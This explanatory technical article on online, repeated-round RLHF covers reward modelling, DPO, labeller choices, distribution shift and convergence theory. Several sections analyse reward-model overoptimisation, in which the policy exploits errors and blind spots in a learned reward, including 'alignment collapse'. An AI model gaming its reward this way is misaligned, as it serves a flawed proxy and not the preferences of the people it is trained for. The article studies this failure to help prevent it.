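# Online RLHF with repeated preference collection, and the analysis of its distribution shift

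## How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices to train a language model to produce the kind of response they prefer. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the model is trained on thousands of such choices. Developers use RLHF for goals that are hard to write down as a rule, such as being helpful or summarising a forum post well. It is part of post-training, which follows the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists it among today's post-training methods, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

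Textbook RLHF runs once. Developers fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, collect comparisons between its responses, fit a reward model (a second model that scores responses to predict which ones people prefer), and train the language model to score well. Online RLHF repeats everything after the first step. The updated model generates new responses, people compare them, and the next update uses those comparisons. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after a single pass, and developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

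### One round, step by step

A language model is a policy $\pi$ that, given a prompt $x$, assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to every possible response $y$. The starting model, $\pi_0$, usually comes from supervised fine-tuning.

```
Input: starting model π0, a pool of prompts,
       old comparisons D (may be empty)
π ← π0
for round t = 1, ..., T:
    repeat m times:
        draw a prompt x from the pool
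        draw two responses y1, y2 from π(· | x)
        ask the labeller which is better
        add (x, winner y+, loser y−) to D
    fit a reward model r to the comparisons in D
    update π to earn high reward under r
        without moving far from π0
return the best π of the T rounds, judged on held-out prompts
```

Papers start the loop at different steps, but the cycle is the same. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) starts each round by fitting the reward and ends it with human annotators labelling new pairs, while *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) starts with sampling. The amount of data collected per round varies much more. The algorithm that Chen and colleagues analyse collects one pair per round ($m=1$), whereas *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a widely copied open recipe, used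 three rounds of 20,000 prompts each.

The most important line is the one that draws responses from $\pi$. After the first round, $\pi$ depends on the comparisons in D, and the next comparisons depend on $\pi$, so the data distribution shifts. Offline RLHF has no such dependence. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) compares the two settings. In the offline setting, the learner fits a reward to a fixed log of comparisons between responses from $\pi_0$. In the online setting, the reward fitted to the first $t-1$ observations determines the policy that collects observation $t$.

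### From comparisons to a reward

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how choices relate to scores. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}+e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A gap of 0.5 gives the better response a 62% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is then the function $r$ that makes the observed choices most likely, which is to say the one that minimises

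$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

In practice $r$ is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding any amount $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that two rewards that differ only by $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal policy for the objective below, so not knowing the level is harmless there.

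A more serious worry is that Bradley-Terry requires preferences to be transitive, so people who prefer A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point to evidence that human choices break this rule, and argue that pooling the choices of different groups makes the problem worse. They also note that fitted Bradley-Terry models reach an accuracy of only about 70%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if Bradley-Terry held exactly, a perfect reward model would predict only 62% of the choices between responses half a point apart in reward. Ye and colleagues drop the reward, train a model that reads both responses and outputs a preference probability, and look for a policy that no other policy beats. The derivations that follow and most of the theory rely on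 Bradley-Terry.

### From a reward to a policy

The update step balances reward against distance from the starting model. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts more weight on responses that were improbable under $\pi_0$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

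This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward in the objective yields

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_r(\cdot|x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

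The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_r(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

A toy example shows how strong this reweighting can be. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, with probabilities 10% and 90% under $\pi_0$. A's reward is higher by 0.5, so people prefer it 62% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^5\approx148$, and its probability rises from 10% to 94%. With $\beta=0.5$, it rises only to 23%. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

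Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model because it sums over every possible response, so developers approximate $\pi_r$ with reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores each with $r(x,y)-\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$, and takes many small steps that raise the probability of responses that score well. A newer related algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

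### Removing the separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It starts from the rearranged solution above, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_0)$ plus a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels:

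$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\Big).$$

The preference probability now contains only policies. Replacing the unknown $\pi_r$ with the policy in training, and again asking for the observed choices to be as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\Big).$$

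Each gradient step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is larger for pairs in which the loser has the higher implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. In the pseudocode, the lines that fit $r$ and update $\pi$ merge into one. Dong and colleagues note that the merged and separate steps reach the same policy with perfect optimisation. In real training runs, the resulting policies may differ.

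The DPO loss does not depend on who wrote the two responses, so training can use pairs from an older model or a competitor's. This made DPO popular for offline training and also makes it easy to run in rounds.

### Two loops that share a name

In this literature, "online" can refer to either an inner or an outer training loop. In the inner loop, PPO or GRPO samples fresh responses at every step, and a reward model scores them. The reward model is usually fitted before policy training begins and then frozen, so only the policy changes. In the outer loop, shown in the pseudocode, new preferences are collected and the reward changes as well. A single outer round can contain thousands of inner steps.

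Published definitions of online learning blur the distinction between the inner reinforcement-learning loop and repeated preference collection. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) defines learning as online whenever the current policy generates the responses and a preference function judges them immediately. That function can be a person, a reward model or another language model. By this definition, the reinforcement-learning stage of one-pass RLHF is online, even though people make no new comparisons after the start. The instruction-following experiments in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) are also online in this sense, with one off-the-shelf reward model scoring every response. We can learn little about repeated preference collection from results about the inner loop, because the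 human preference data never changes there. Guo and colleagues warn that a frozen reward model may judge badly once the policy's outputs have changed. They write that retraining it alongside the policy is possible but complicated and costly.

Data are on-policy when the current model generated them. This is separate from whether the loop is online, and an online loop can still train mostly on off-policy data. In a round of 20,000 prompts, the first gradient step uses the current model's own responses, but by the last step the model has changed and the responses come from an older version. Comparisons kept from earlier rounds come from even older versions. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, and they tested values of 5, 10 and 100 in between.

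Large systems seldom run at exactly $s=1$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a set-up in which some machines generate responses while others train and send them new weights every few steps. Training remained stable with updates every one to four steps, without a strict guarantee that the data were on-policy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such asynchronous training as increasingly central to post-training and study lags of up to 128 steps.

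Outer loops also differ in how many comparisons they collect between policy updates. Ye and colleagues reserve the name "iterative RLHF" for loops that collect large batches between infrequent updates, and contrast it with the sequential setting of much theory, where the policy changes after every pair. They choose batches because updating a language model is expensive. Guo and colleagues labelled 128 pairs at each update and needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 pairs, before the model's behaviour visibly changed. A program can label on that schedule, but human annotators would have to keep pace with every gradient step, so loops with human labellers run in large rounds.

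### Who supplies the labels

As the name RLHF implies, people can provide the preference labels, but they are the slowest and most expensive source. They also make mistakes when short of time or attention, and a small team may not represent the eventual users, as Ye and colleagues point out.

A second language model can replace the human raters. Guo and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM 2 to choose between two responses and found that it agreed with human raters about 70% of the time. Such a labeller is easy to redirect. When they prompted it to favour "helpful and very short" answers, the trained model's responses fell from about 120 tokens (word pieces) to about 40 with no new data collection, but human ratings of quality also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5. Larger labellers generally produced better policies. The drawback of using a model as the labeller is that the policy learns its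 preferences, including any biases that people don't share.

The cheapest way to label new responses is with a reward model trained in advance. Dong and colleagues did this because open-source groups cannot afford continuous human labelling. They trained a reward model on public preference datasets and used it to rank every new response. The loop then collects fresh comparisons but no new information about human preferences, so any gain has to come from applying what the reward model has already learned to new responses. Dong and colleagues conjecture that this works because a reward model generalises better than a policy does. The reward model's biases also carry over into the new comparisons. Its scores rose slightly with response length (an average correlation of 0.06, against 0.19 for a rival reward model). Guo and colleagues compared labellers directly by training one policy on a frozen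 reward model's choices and another on a prompted language model's. The first policy won fewer than 30% of their head-to-head comparisons, with a third AI model as judge.

In "self-rewarding" training, the policy judges its own responses, so each update changes both how it writes responses and how it labels them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with its own use of outside labels. *AERO* (2026) combines two sources of labels in one loop. Several reward models score each pair of responses. If they disagree, the pair goes to a trusted "oracle" labeller, and if they agree, the preference they agree on becomes the label. The policy trains on both kinds of pair, but the reward models train only on the oracle's labels, so they don't learn from their own guesses.

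### What the pseudocode leaves open

The table compares three published set-ups. Two projects can run "iterative DPO", or something close to it, and still differ in almost every row.

| Choice | Dong and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller | Reward model fitted in advance | Preference model standing in for people | Prompted language model |
| Schedule | Three rounds of 20,000 prompts | Three large rounds | 128 pairs at every update |
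| Old comparisons | Kept | Kept | Dropped after one update |
| Each round starts from | Last round's model | $\pi_0$ | Current model |
| Penalty measured against | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ |
| Responses compared | Best and worst of several samples | A plain sample and the best of four | Two plain samples |

Keeping old comparisons gives the reward model more training data, but some of it may cover responses that the current policy no longer produces. Dropping them keeps the data close to on-policy but wastes labels, which matters most when people supplied them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which reports on a deployed chat system, describes adding each new batch to the reward model's training data. It attributes the lack of conflict between old and new batches to annotation guidelines that stayed nearly the same throughout.

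If each round restarts from $\pi_0$, the new policy depends only on the pooled data, but training takes more compute as the pool grows. Continuing from the last model takes less compute, but the result then depends on the order in which the data arrived. Dong and colleagues continued from the last model and saw no loss of performance, while halving the training time.

The choice of reference policy looks like a detail and is not one. Most of these projects penalise movement away from $\pi_0$ in every round. Xiong and colleagues mention a concurrent project, by Hoang Tran, that instead used the previous round's model as the reference, and Lanchantin and colleagues allow the reference to follow the generating model. Inserting the closed-form solution into itself shows what this does. If round $t$ takes $\pi_{t-1}$ as its reference and fits a reward $r_t$, then after $T$ rounds

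$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\exp\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_T(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

When the fitted reward stays the same from round to round, $T$ rounds with a moving reference are equivalent to a single update with the penalty cut to $\beta/T$. In the toy case with $\beta=0.5$, response A would stay at 23% if the reference remained $\pi_0$, but would reach 69% after three rounds with a moving reference. Each step is small, but the total distance from $\pi_0$ has no limit. Xiong and colleagues also point out that a moving reference amounts to optimising the reward without the penalty.

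The last choice is where the two responses come from. By default, both are sampled from the current policy. *General Exploratory Bonus* criticises this as passive, since the policy's own randomness is then the only source of variety. A confident policy will often produce two nearly identical responses, and comparing them provides little information. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic's early Claude project addressed this by pairing models from different points in training, and Meta's Llama 2 project by varying the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal to draw one response from the current policy and one from its predecessor. Dong and colleagues sampled several responses at two temperatures and kept the best and the worst. This widens the gap between the two responses while keeping them close to the policy, since picking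 the best of eight samples moves the distribution by at most $\log 8 - 7/8 \approx 1.2$ in KL divergence.

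## Why the data distribution moves and why that is hard to analyse

Up to normalisation, the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty is $\pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The reward sits in the exponent, and so do the reward model's mistakes. Write the fitted reward as $\hat r = r^* + e$, where $e$ is the error. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\hat r}(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{r^*}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{r^*}(y_2|x)}\cdot \exp\Big(\frac{e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

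Suppose the reward model overrates $y_1$ relative to $y_2$ by 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ are then $e^3\approx20$ times too high. At $\beta=0.05$, the default in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), they are $e^6\approx400$ times too high.

A reward error of 0.3 is hard to detect from the labels. If two responses are equally good, people split 50–50 between them, while a reward model with this error predicts 57–43. Telling those splits apart takes roughly 180 comparisons of the same two responses, and a typical preference dataset has one or a few per pair.

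Optimisation also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose the reward model's errors $e$ on $\pi_0$'s responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, independent of true quality. Reweighting by $\exp(e/\beta)$ moves the mean error from zero to $s^2/\beta$. With $s=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the mean error becomes 0.9, or three standard deviations. Fewer than 1 in 700 of $\pi_0$'s responses have an error that large, but such responses are typical of the new policy. Real errors are neither normal nor independent of quality, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism as an exponential tilting of the starting policy. The reward model is trained on one set of responses but has to be accurate on another.

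### Low training error, high regret

Regret is the true reward that a learned policy gives up compared with the best policy available. Fluri and colleagues argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that a reward model with a small error on its training data need not lead to a policy with small regret.

A reward model can have a small average error under the current policy and still make the next policy much worse. Suppose $\pi_0$ generates a bad response C once in a thousand times. C's true reward is 1 below that of every other response, but the reward model scores it 1 above them. On all other responses the reward model is exactly right. Its mean squared error under $\pi_0$ is then 0.004, and about 2 in 1,000 training pairs contain C. At $\beta=0.1$, the update multiplies the odds of C by $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$. The new policy therefore generates C 96% of the time,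 and its expected true reward falls by almost 1.

The sign of the error affects whether anyone notices it. If the reward model had underrated C by 2 points, the policy would have stopped producing C and nobody would have noticed the mistake.

The general version of this arithmetic involves a coverage coefficient. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the gap between learned and true performance using the reward model's error on its training distribution and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that distribution. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of this kind:

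$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{C_\pi\cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y|x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, $C_\pi$ is about 915, so a squared error of 0.004 allows an average error of up to 1.91 under the new policy. The actual average error is also 1.91, because all of the error is on the response that the policy has moved towards. Errors are usually more spread out, which makes the bound loose. A large coefficient therefore removes the guarantee of a small average error, but it does not prove that the policy is bad.

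There is a similar difference between how DPO could fail and how it has been shown to fail. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) discuss a counterexample by Song and colleagues, in which a reward function is close to the true one but corresponds to a policy far from $\pi_0$. They point out that nobody has shown DPO would ever output that reward function.

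### Two problems under one name

Papers on online RLHF use "distribution shift" for two different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

One problem is a stale reward model, which developers fit on responses from an earlier policy and then use to score responses from the current one. Ackermann and colleagues study this problem, as do Lang, Huang and Li (2024) in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. The problem gets worse as the current policy moves further from the earlier one, and the example with C is an extreme case.

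The other problem is a loss whose data depend on the parameters in training. If $\theta$ stands for those parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of comparisons that the resulting policy generates, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both how well the model predicts each comparison $z$ and which comparisons are collected. Standard training treats the batch as fixed and differentiates only $\ell$, which omits the gradient term for the change in $D(\theta)$. In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use "distribution shift" to mean this in iterative RLHF. The responses at round $t$ come from the policy that is optimal under reward $r_t$, so the data used to train the reward depend on the reward.

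Fresh sampling reduces the first problem but not the second. Even if every gradient step uses newly sampled responses, $D(\theta)$ still moves with $\theta$, and the usual gradient still omits this dependence. A model trained on a fixed log of comparisons has no self-dependent loss, but its learned reward can be badly stale.

The purpose of the loss determines whether ignoring the dependence is a mistake. A perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.69 on pairs of equal quality and 0.37 on pairs two points apart. A policy could therefore lower $L(\theta)$ by making its responses more uneven in quality, without making the reward model any better at predicting people's choices. The full gradient includes this incentive, which the usual gradient omits. The usual gradient is enough for anyone who only wants an accurate reward model for the current responses.

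This ambiguity affects how to read some strong claims in the literature. Ding and colleagues write that most online methods ignore the dependence and align less well as a result. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, call existing online pipelines largely heuristic and say that they "do not analytically control" the shift. This reasonably describes how most training code treats the self-dependent loss, but if the shift means stale rewards, it would understate what repeated labelling does, since comparing the current policy's responses is itself a way to control staleness, even without a theorem. Lang and colleagues agree that repeated collection may help, but object that it makes the system more complicated and harder to optimise.

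### Lost precision or a different answer

The harm from a stale reward depends on whether the reward model can represent the true preferences. If it can, the shift makes the reward estimate less precise, and more labels fix this. Otherwise, the best available fit changes with the sampling distribution, and no number of labels from the old distribution will produce the best fit for the new one.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, by Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), makes the favourable half precise. In covariate shift the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. Here that means the policy writes different responses while people still choose between any two given responses as before. If the model is well specified, so that some setting of its parameters matches the truth, then ordinary maximum likelihood on the old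 data has an excess prediction loss on the new data of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(I_{\text{new}}\, I_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

ignoring a logarithmic factor. The matrices $I$ are Fisher information, which measures how sharply data from each distribution pin down the parameters, and $n$ is the number of labels. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no cleverer use of the old data does better by more than a constant factor.

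A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is linear in $d$ features is logistic regression on feature differences, which is one of the cases Ge and colleagues work out. In their set-up, the old inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, and the new ones lie on the same sphere moved a distance $r$ in a direction that doesn't affect the true label. With $n$ labels, the loss on the new inputs is of order $(d+r^2)/n$. For 100 features, moving the sphere by its own radius ($r=10$) doubles the loss, and moving it by three times the radius multiplies the loss by ten, which ten times as many labels would offset. The theorem only applies when $n$ exceeds a threshold that grows like $d^4(1+r^6)$, or about $10^{14}$ labels for $d=100$ and $r=10$, though Ge and colleagues concede that this threshold may not be tight. The result also concerns prediction loss, and the policy update can still amplify a small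 prediction error.

Ge and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can settle on the wrong parameters no matter how much data it gets. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that the uncorrected fit can then differ drastically from the best one. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, can correct this but makes the estimates noisier.

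Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give the key result for preference learning in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They ask which Bradley-Terry reward best fits unlimited data from a policy $\pi$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the fitted model must reproduce every response's average win rate against $\pi$, but need not reproduce the win rate for any particular pair. These averages depend on how often $\pi$ produces each opposing response, so if the preferences don't fit Bradley-Terry, the best reward depends on $\pi$.

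Suppose, for example, that people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, but are split evenly between A and C. No Bradley-Terry model fits these numbers, because the first two would imply that A beats C 93% of the time. The fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate, and B's average exceeds A's whenever C makes up more than 20% of the responses.

Suppose the loop starts with a policy $\pi_0$ that writes A, B and C with probabilities 30%, 30% and 40%. Even with unlimited labels, the best-fitting reward scores B 0.43 points above A, and at $\beta=0.1$ the new policy writes B 99% of the time. It almost never writes C, so the next batch consists almost entirely of A and B. People prefer A in 60% of the pairs that contain both, so a reward fitted to this batch ranks A first, even though their preferences haven't changed.

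A small shift in the data distribution can change what DPO learns. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), users have different preferences, and raising one response's share of the data from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses how DPO ranks two other responses, even with complete coverage and infinite data.

DPO can be misspecified even when Bradley-Terry holds exactly, because the policy may be too rigid. Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises the parameter, but this also makes the second response, the best of the three, less likely. With only such comparisons and $\beta=1$,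 the average true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If most comparisons are between the first and second responses, DPO correctly lowers the parameter. The starting policy is uniform over the three responses, so poor coverage can't explain the failure.

Researchers disagree about how often real reward models are in this regime. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make their setting approximately well specified. Ackermann and colleagues assume instead that their model generally cannot represent the true human reward. They need this assumption to conclude that a reward model fitted on the first policy's responses stays inconsistent for later policies even with unlimited data. If the model could represent the true reward, and the first policy could produce every response, the same fit would be right for every later policy too.

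A larger reward model can address only one source of misspecification. It can represent a more complicated reward function, but any reward function passed through Bradley-Terry implies transitive preferences, whatever the size of the network. Munos and colleagues show that three people with consistent rankings can produce a cycle when their votes are pooled, with two of the three people preferring each response to the next. A preference model that takes both responses as input together, like the one Ye and colleagues train, can represent such a cycle, and Munos and colleagues argue that it is also much less sensitive to the sampling distribution.

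### Why proofs are difficult

Most statistical guarantees, including that of Ge and colleagues, assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. Online RLHF violates this assumption because earlier labels affect which responses are compared next. This dependence can bias even a simple average. Suppose a response has a true win rate of 50%, and the loop compares it once, then compares it a second time only if it won. The recorded win rate is 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages to 37.5%. The average is too low because a loss in the first comparison ends the data collection, so no later win can raise the estimate. Each new label is still unbiased given everything that came before it, and proofs for adaptive data have to rely on that weaker property.

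Successful training also makes the data less informative. If a policy gives 99% of its probability to one response and 1% to another, only about 2% of its pairs contain two different responses, so a round of 20,000 pairs yields about 400 usable comparisons. Some proofs assume this problem does not arise. Wu and colleagues, for example, require the policy's Fisher information to stay above a fixed positive level, but it falls to zero as a policy concentrates on a single response. Their result therefore has little bearing on a policy that has nearly converged on one response.

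Pooling data across rounds provides more data but creates a distribution that no single policy would generate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the first policy writes only long answers and the second only short ones. The pool then contains no pairs that compare a long answer with a short one, although a policy that mixed the two styles equally would produce such pairs half of the time. The learned reward gap between long and short answers therefore depends entirely on how the reward model generalises. Correcting for this requires the probability of each response under the policy that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues have these probabilities for their starting model but leave open how to handle preference data from other policies.

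The performance difference lemma, a standard tool of reinforcement-learning theory, also stops working once the reward depends on the policy. The lemma expresses the gain from replacing one policy with another as an average advantage under a single fixed reward. Wu and colleagues note this problem, so they study the shape of the objective directly. They can guarantee that the original SAIL objective has a well-behaved shape only near the starting parameters.

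Finally, errors carry over from one round to the next, and underestimates are harder to remove because they reduce the data that would correct them. Suppose a response should have a 10% share of the policy but the reward model underrates it by 0.3. At $\beta=0.1$, its share falls to about 0.6%, and it appears in 1% of the next round's pairs instead of 19%. If every round uses $\pi_0$ as the reference policy, an error of 0.3 distorts the odds by a factor of 20 however long it persists, whereas with a moving reference, three rounds with the same error distort them by a factor of $e^9\approx8{,}100$.

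Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the resulting responses can then reinforce the model's overestimates. This effect, which they call alignment collapse, can occur even though overestimates should be easier to fix, since the policy writes the overrated responses and people can mark them down. In their small neural-network simulations, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model could substantially improve the results of standard iterative RLHF.

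## Whether repeated retraining settles down

A developer who retrains the reward model every round wants the process to settle eventually, so that new comparisons produce the same reward model as before and the policy stops changing. The loop could instead oscillate indefinitely. The theory of performative prediction addresses whether retraining settles for any model that changes its own future training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework with examples such as lending, where a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest and thereby makes default more likely.

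### Stable and optimal models

Let $D(\theta)$ again be the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the loss on one data point. Retraining on the latest data replaces $\theta$ with

$$G(\theta) = \arg\min_{\theta'} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big].$$

A model $\theta$ is stable if $G(\theta)=\theta$, meaning no other model fits the data induced by $\theta$ better. A model is optimal if it minimises $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$, where changing $\theta$ also changes the data.

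Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The true probability is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, so a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased. Under squared loss, the stable model has $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the stable model has $\theta=0.222$ and predicts the coin's probabilities exactly. The optimal model has $\theta=0.25$ and, for $X=+1$, predicts 75% when the true probability is 72.5%. Its loss is still slightly lower (0.2000 against 0.2006) because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

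*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), which is mainly about simulations, applies the framework to the outer loop. The model is the reward model, and $D(\theta)$ contains the responses of the policy trained against it. If a reward model is stable, developers can optimise a policy against it, collect new comparisons, refit, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues infer that such a reward model would not be overoptimised. This doesn't follow when the reward model is misspecified, because the best available fit to the policy's own responses can be stable and still rank them wrongly.

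### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three conditions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $L$ times the change in $\theta$ or in $z$.
- **Strong convexity.** For every data point, the loss curves upwards in $\theta$ by at least $\gamma>0$ in every direction.
- **Bounded sensitivity.** The distance between $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$ is at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. They use the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

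If $\varepsilon<\gamma/L$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. The proof compares what happens to two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, in one round. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. By smoothness, the gradient of the average loss then differs by at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. By strong convexity, a gradient change of that size moves the minimum by at most $1/\gamma$ times as much. Therefore

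$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

When the factor is below one, every round brings the model closer to the stable point. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the initial distance. In theory, stable and optimal models are also at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is of little use when the model strongly affects the data, and Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, warn that a stable model may then be a poor substitute for an optimal one.

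Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is dropped. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists. Without strong convexity, retraining can fail even when the model barely affects the data. For example, if the loss is $y\theta$ with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the outcome is $y=\varepsilon\theta$, retraining makes $\theta$ jump between $-1$ and $1$ however small $\varepsilon$ is.

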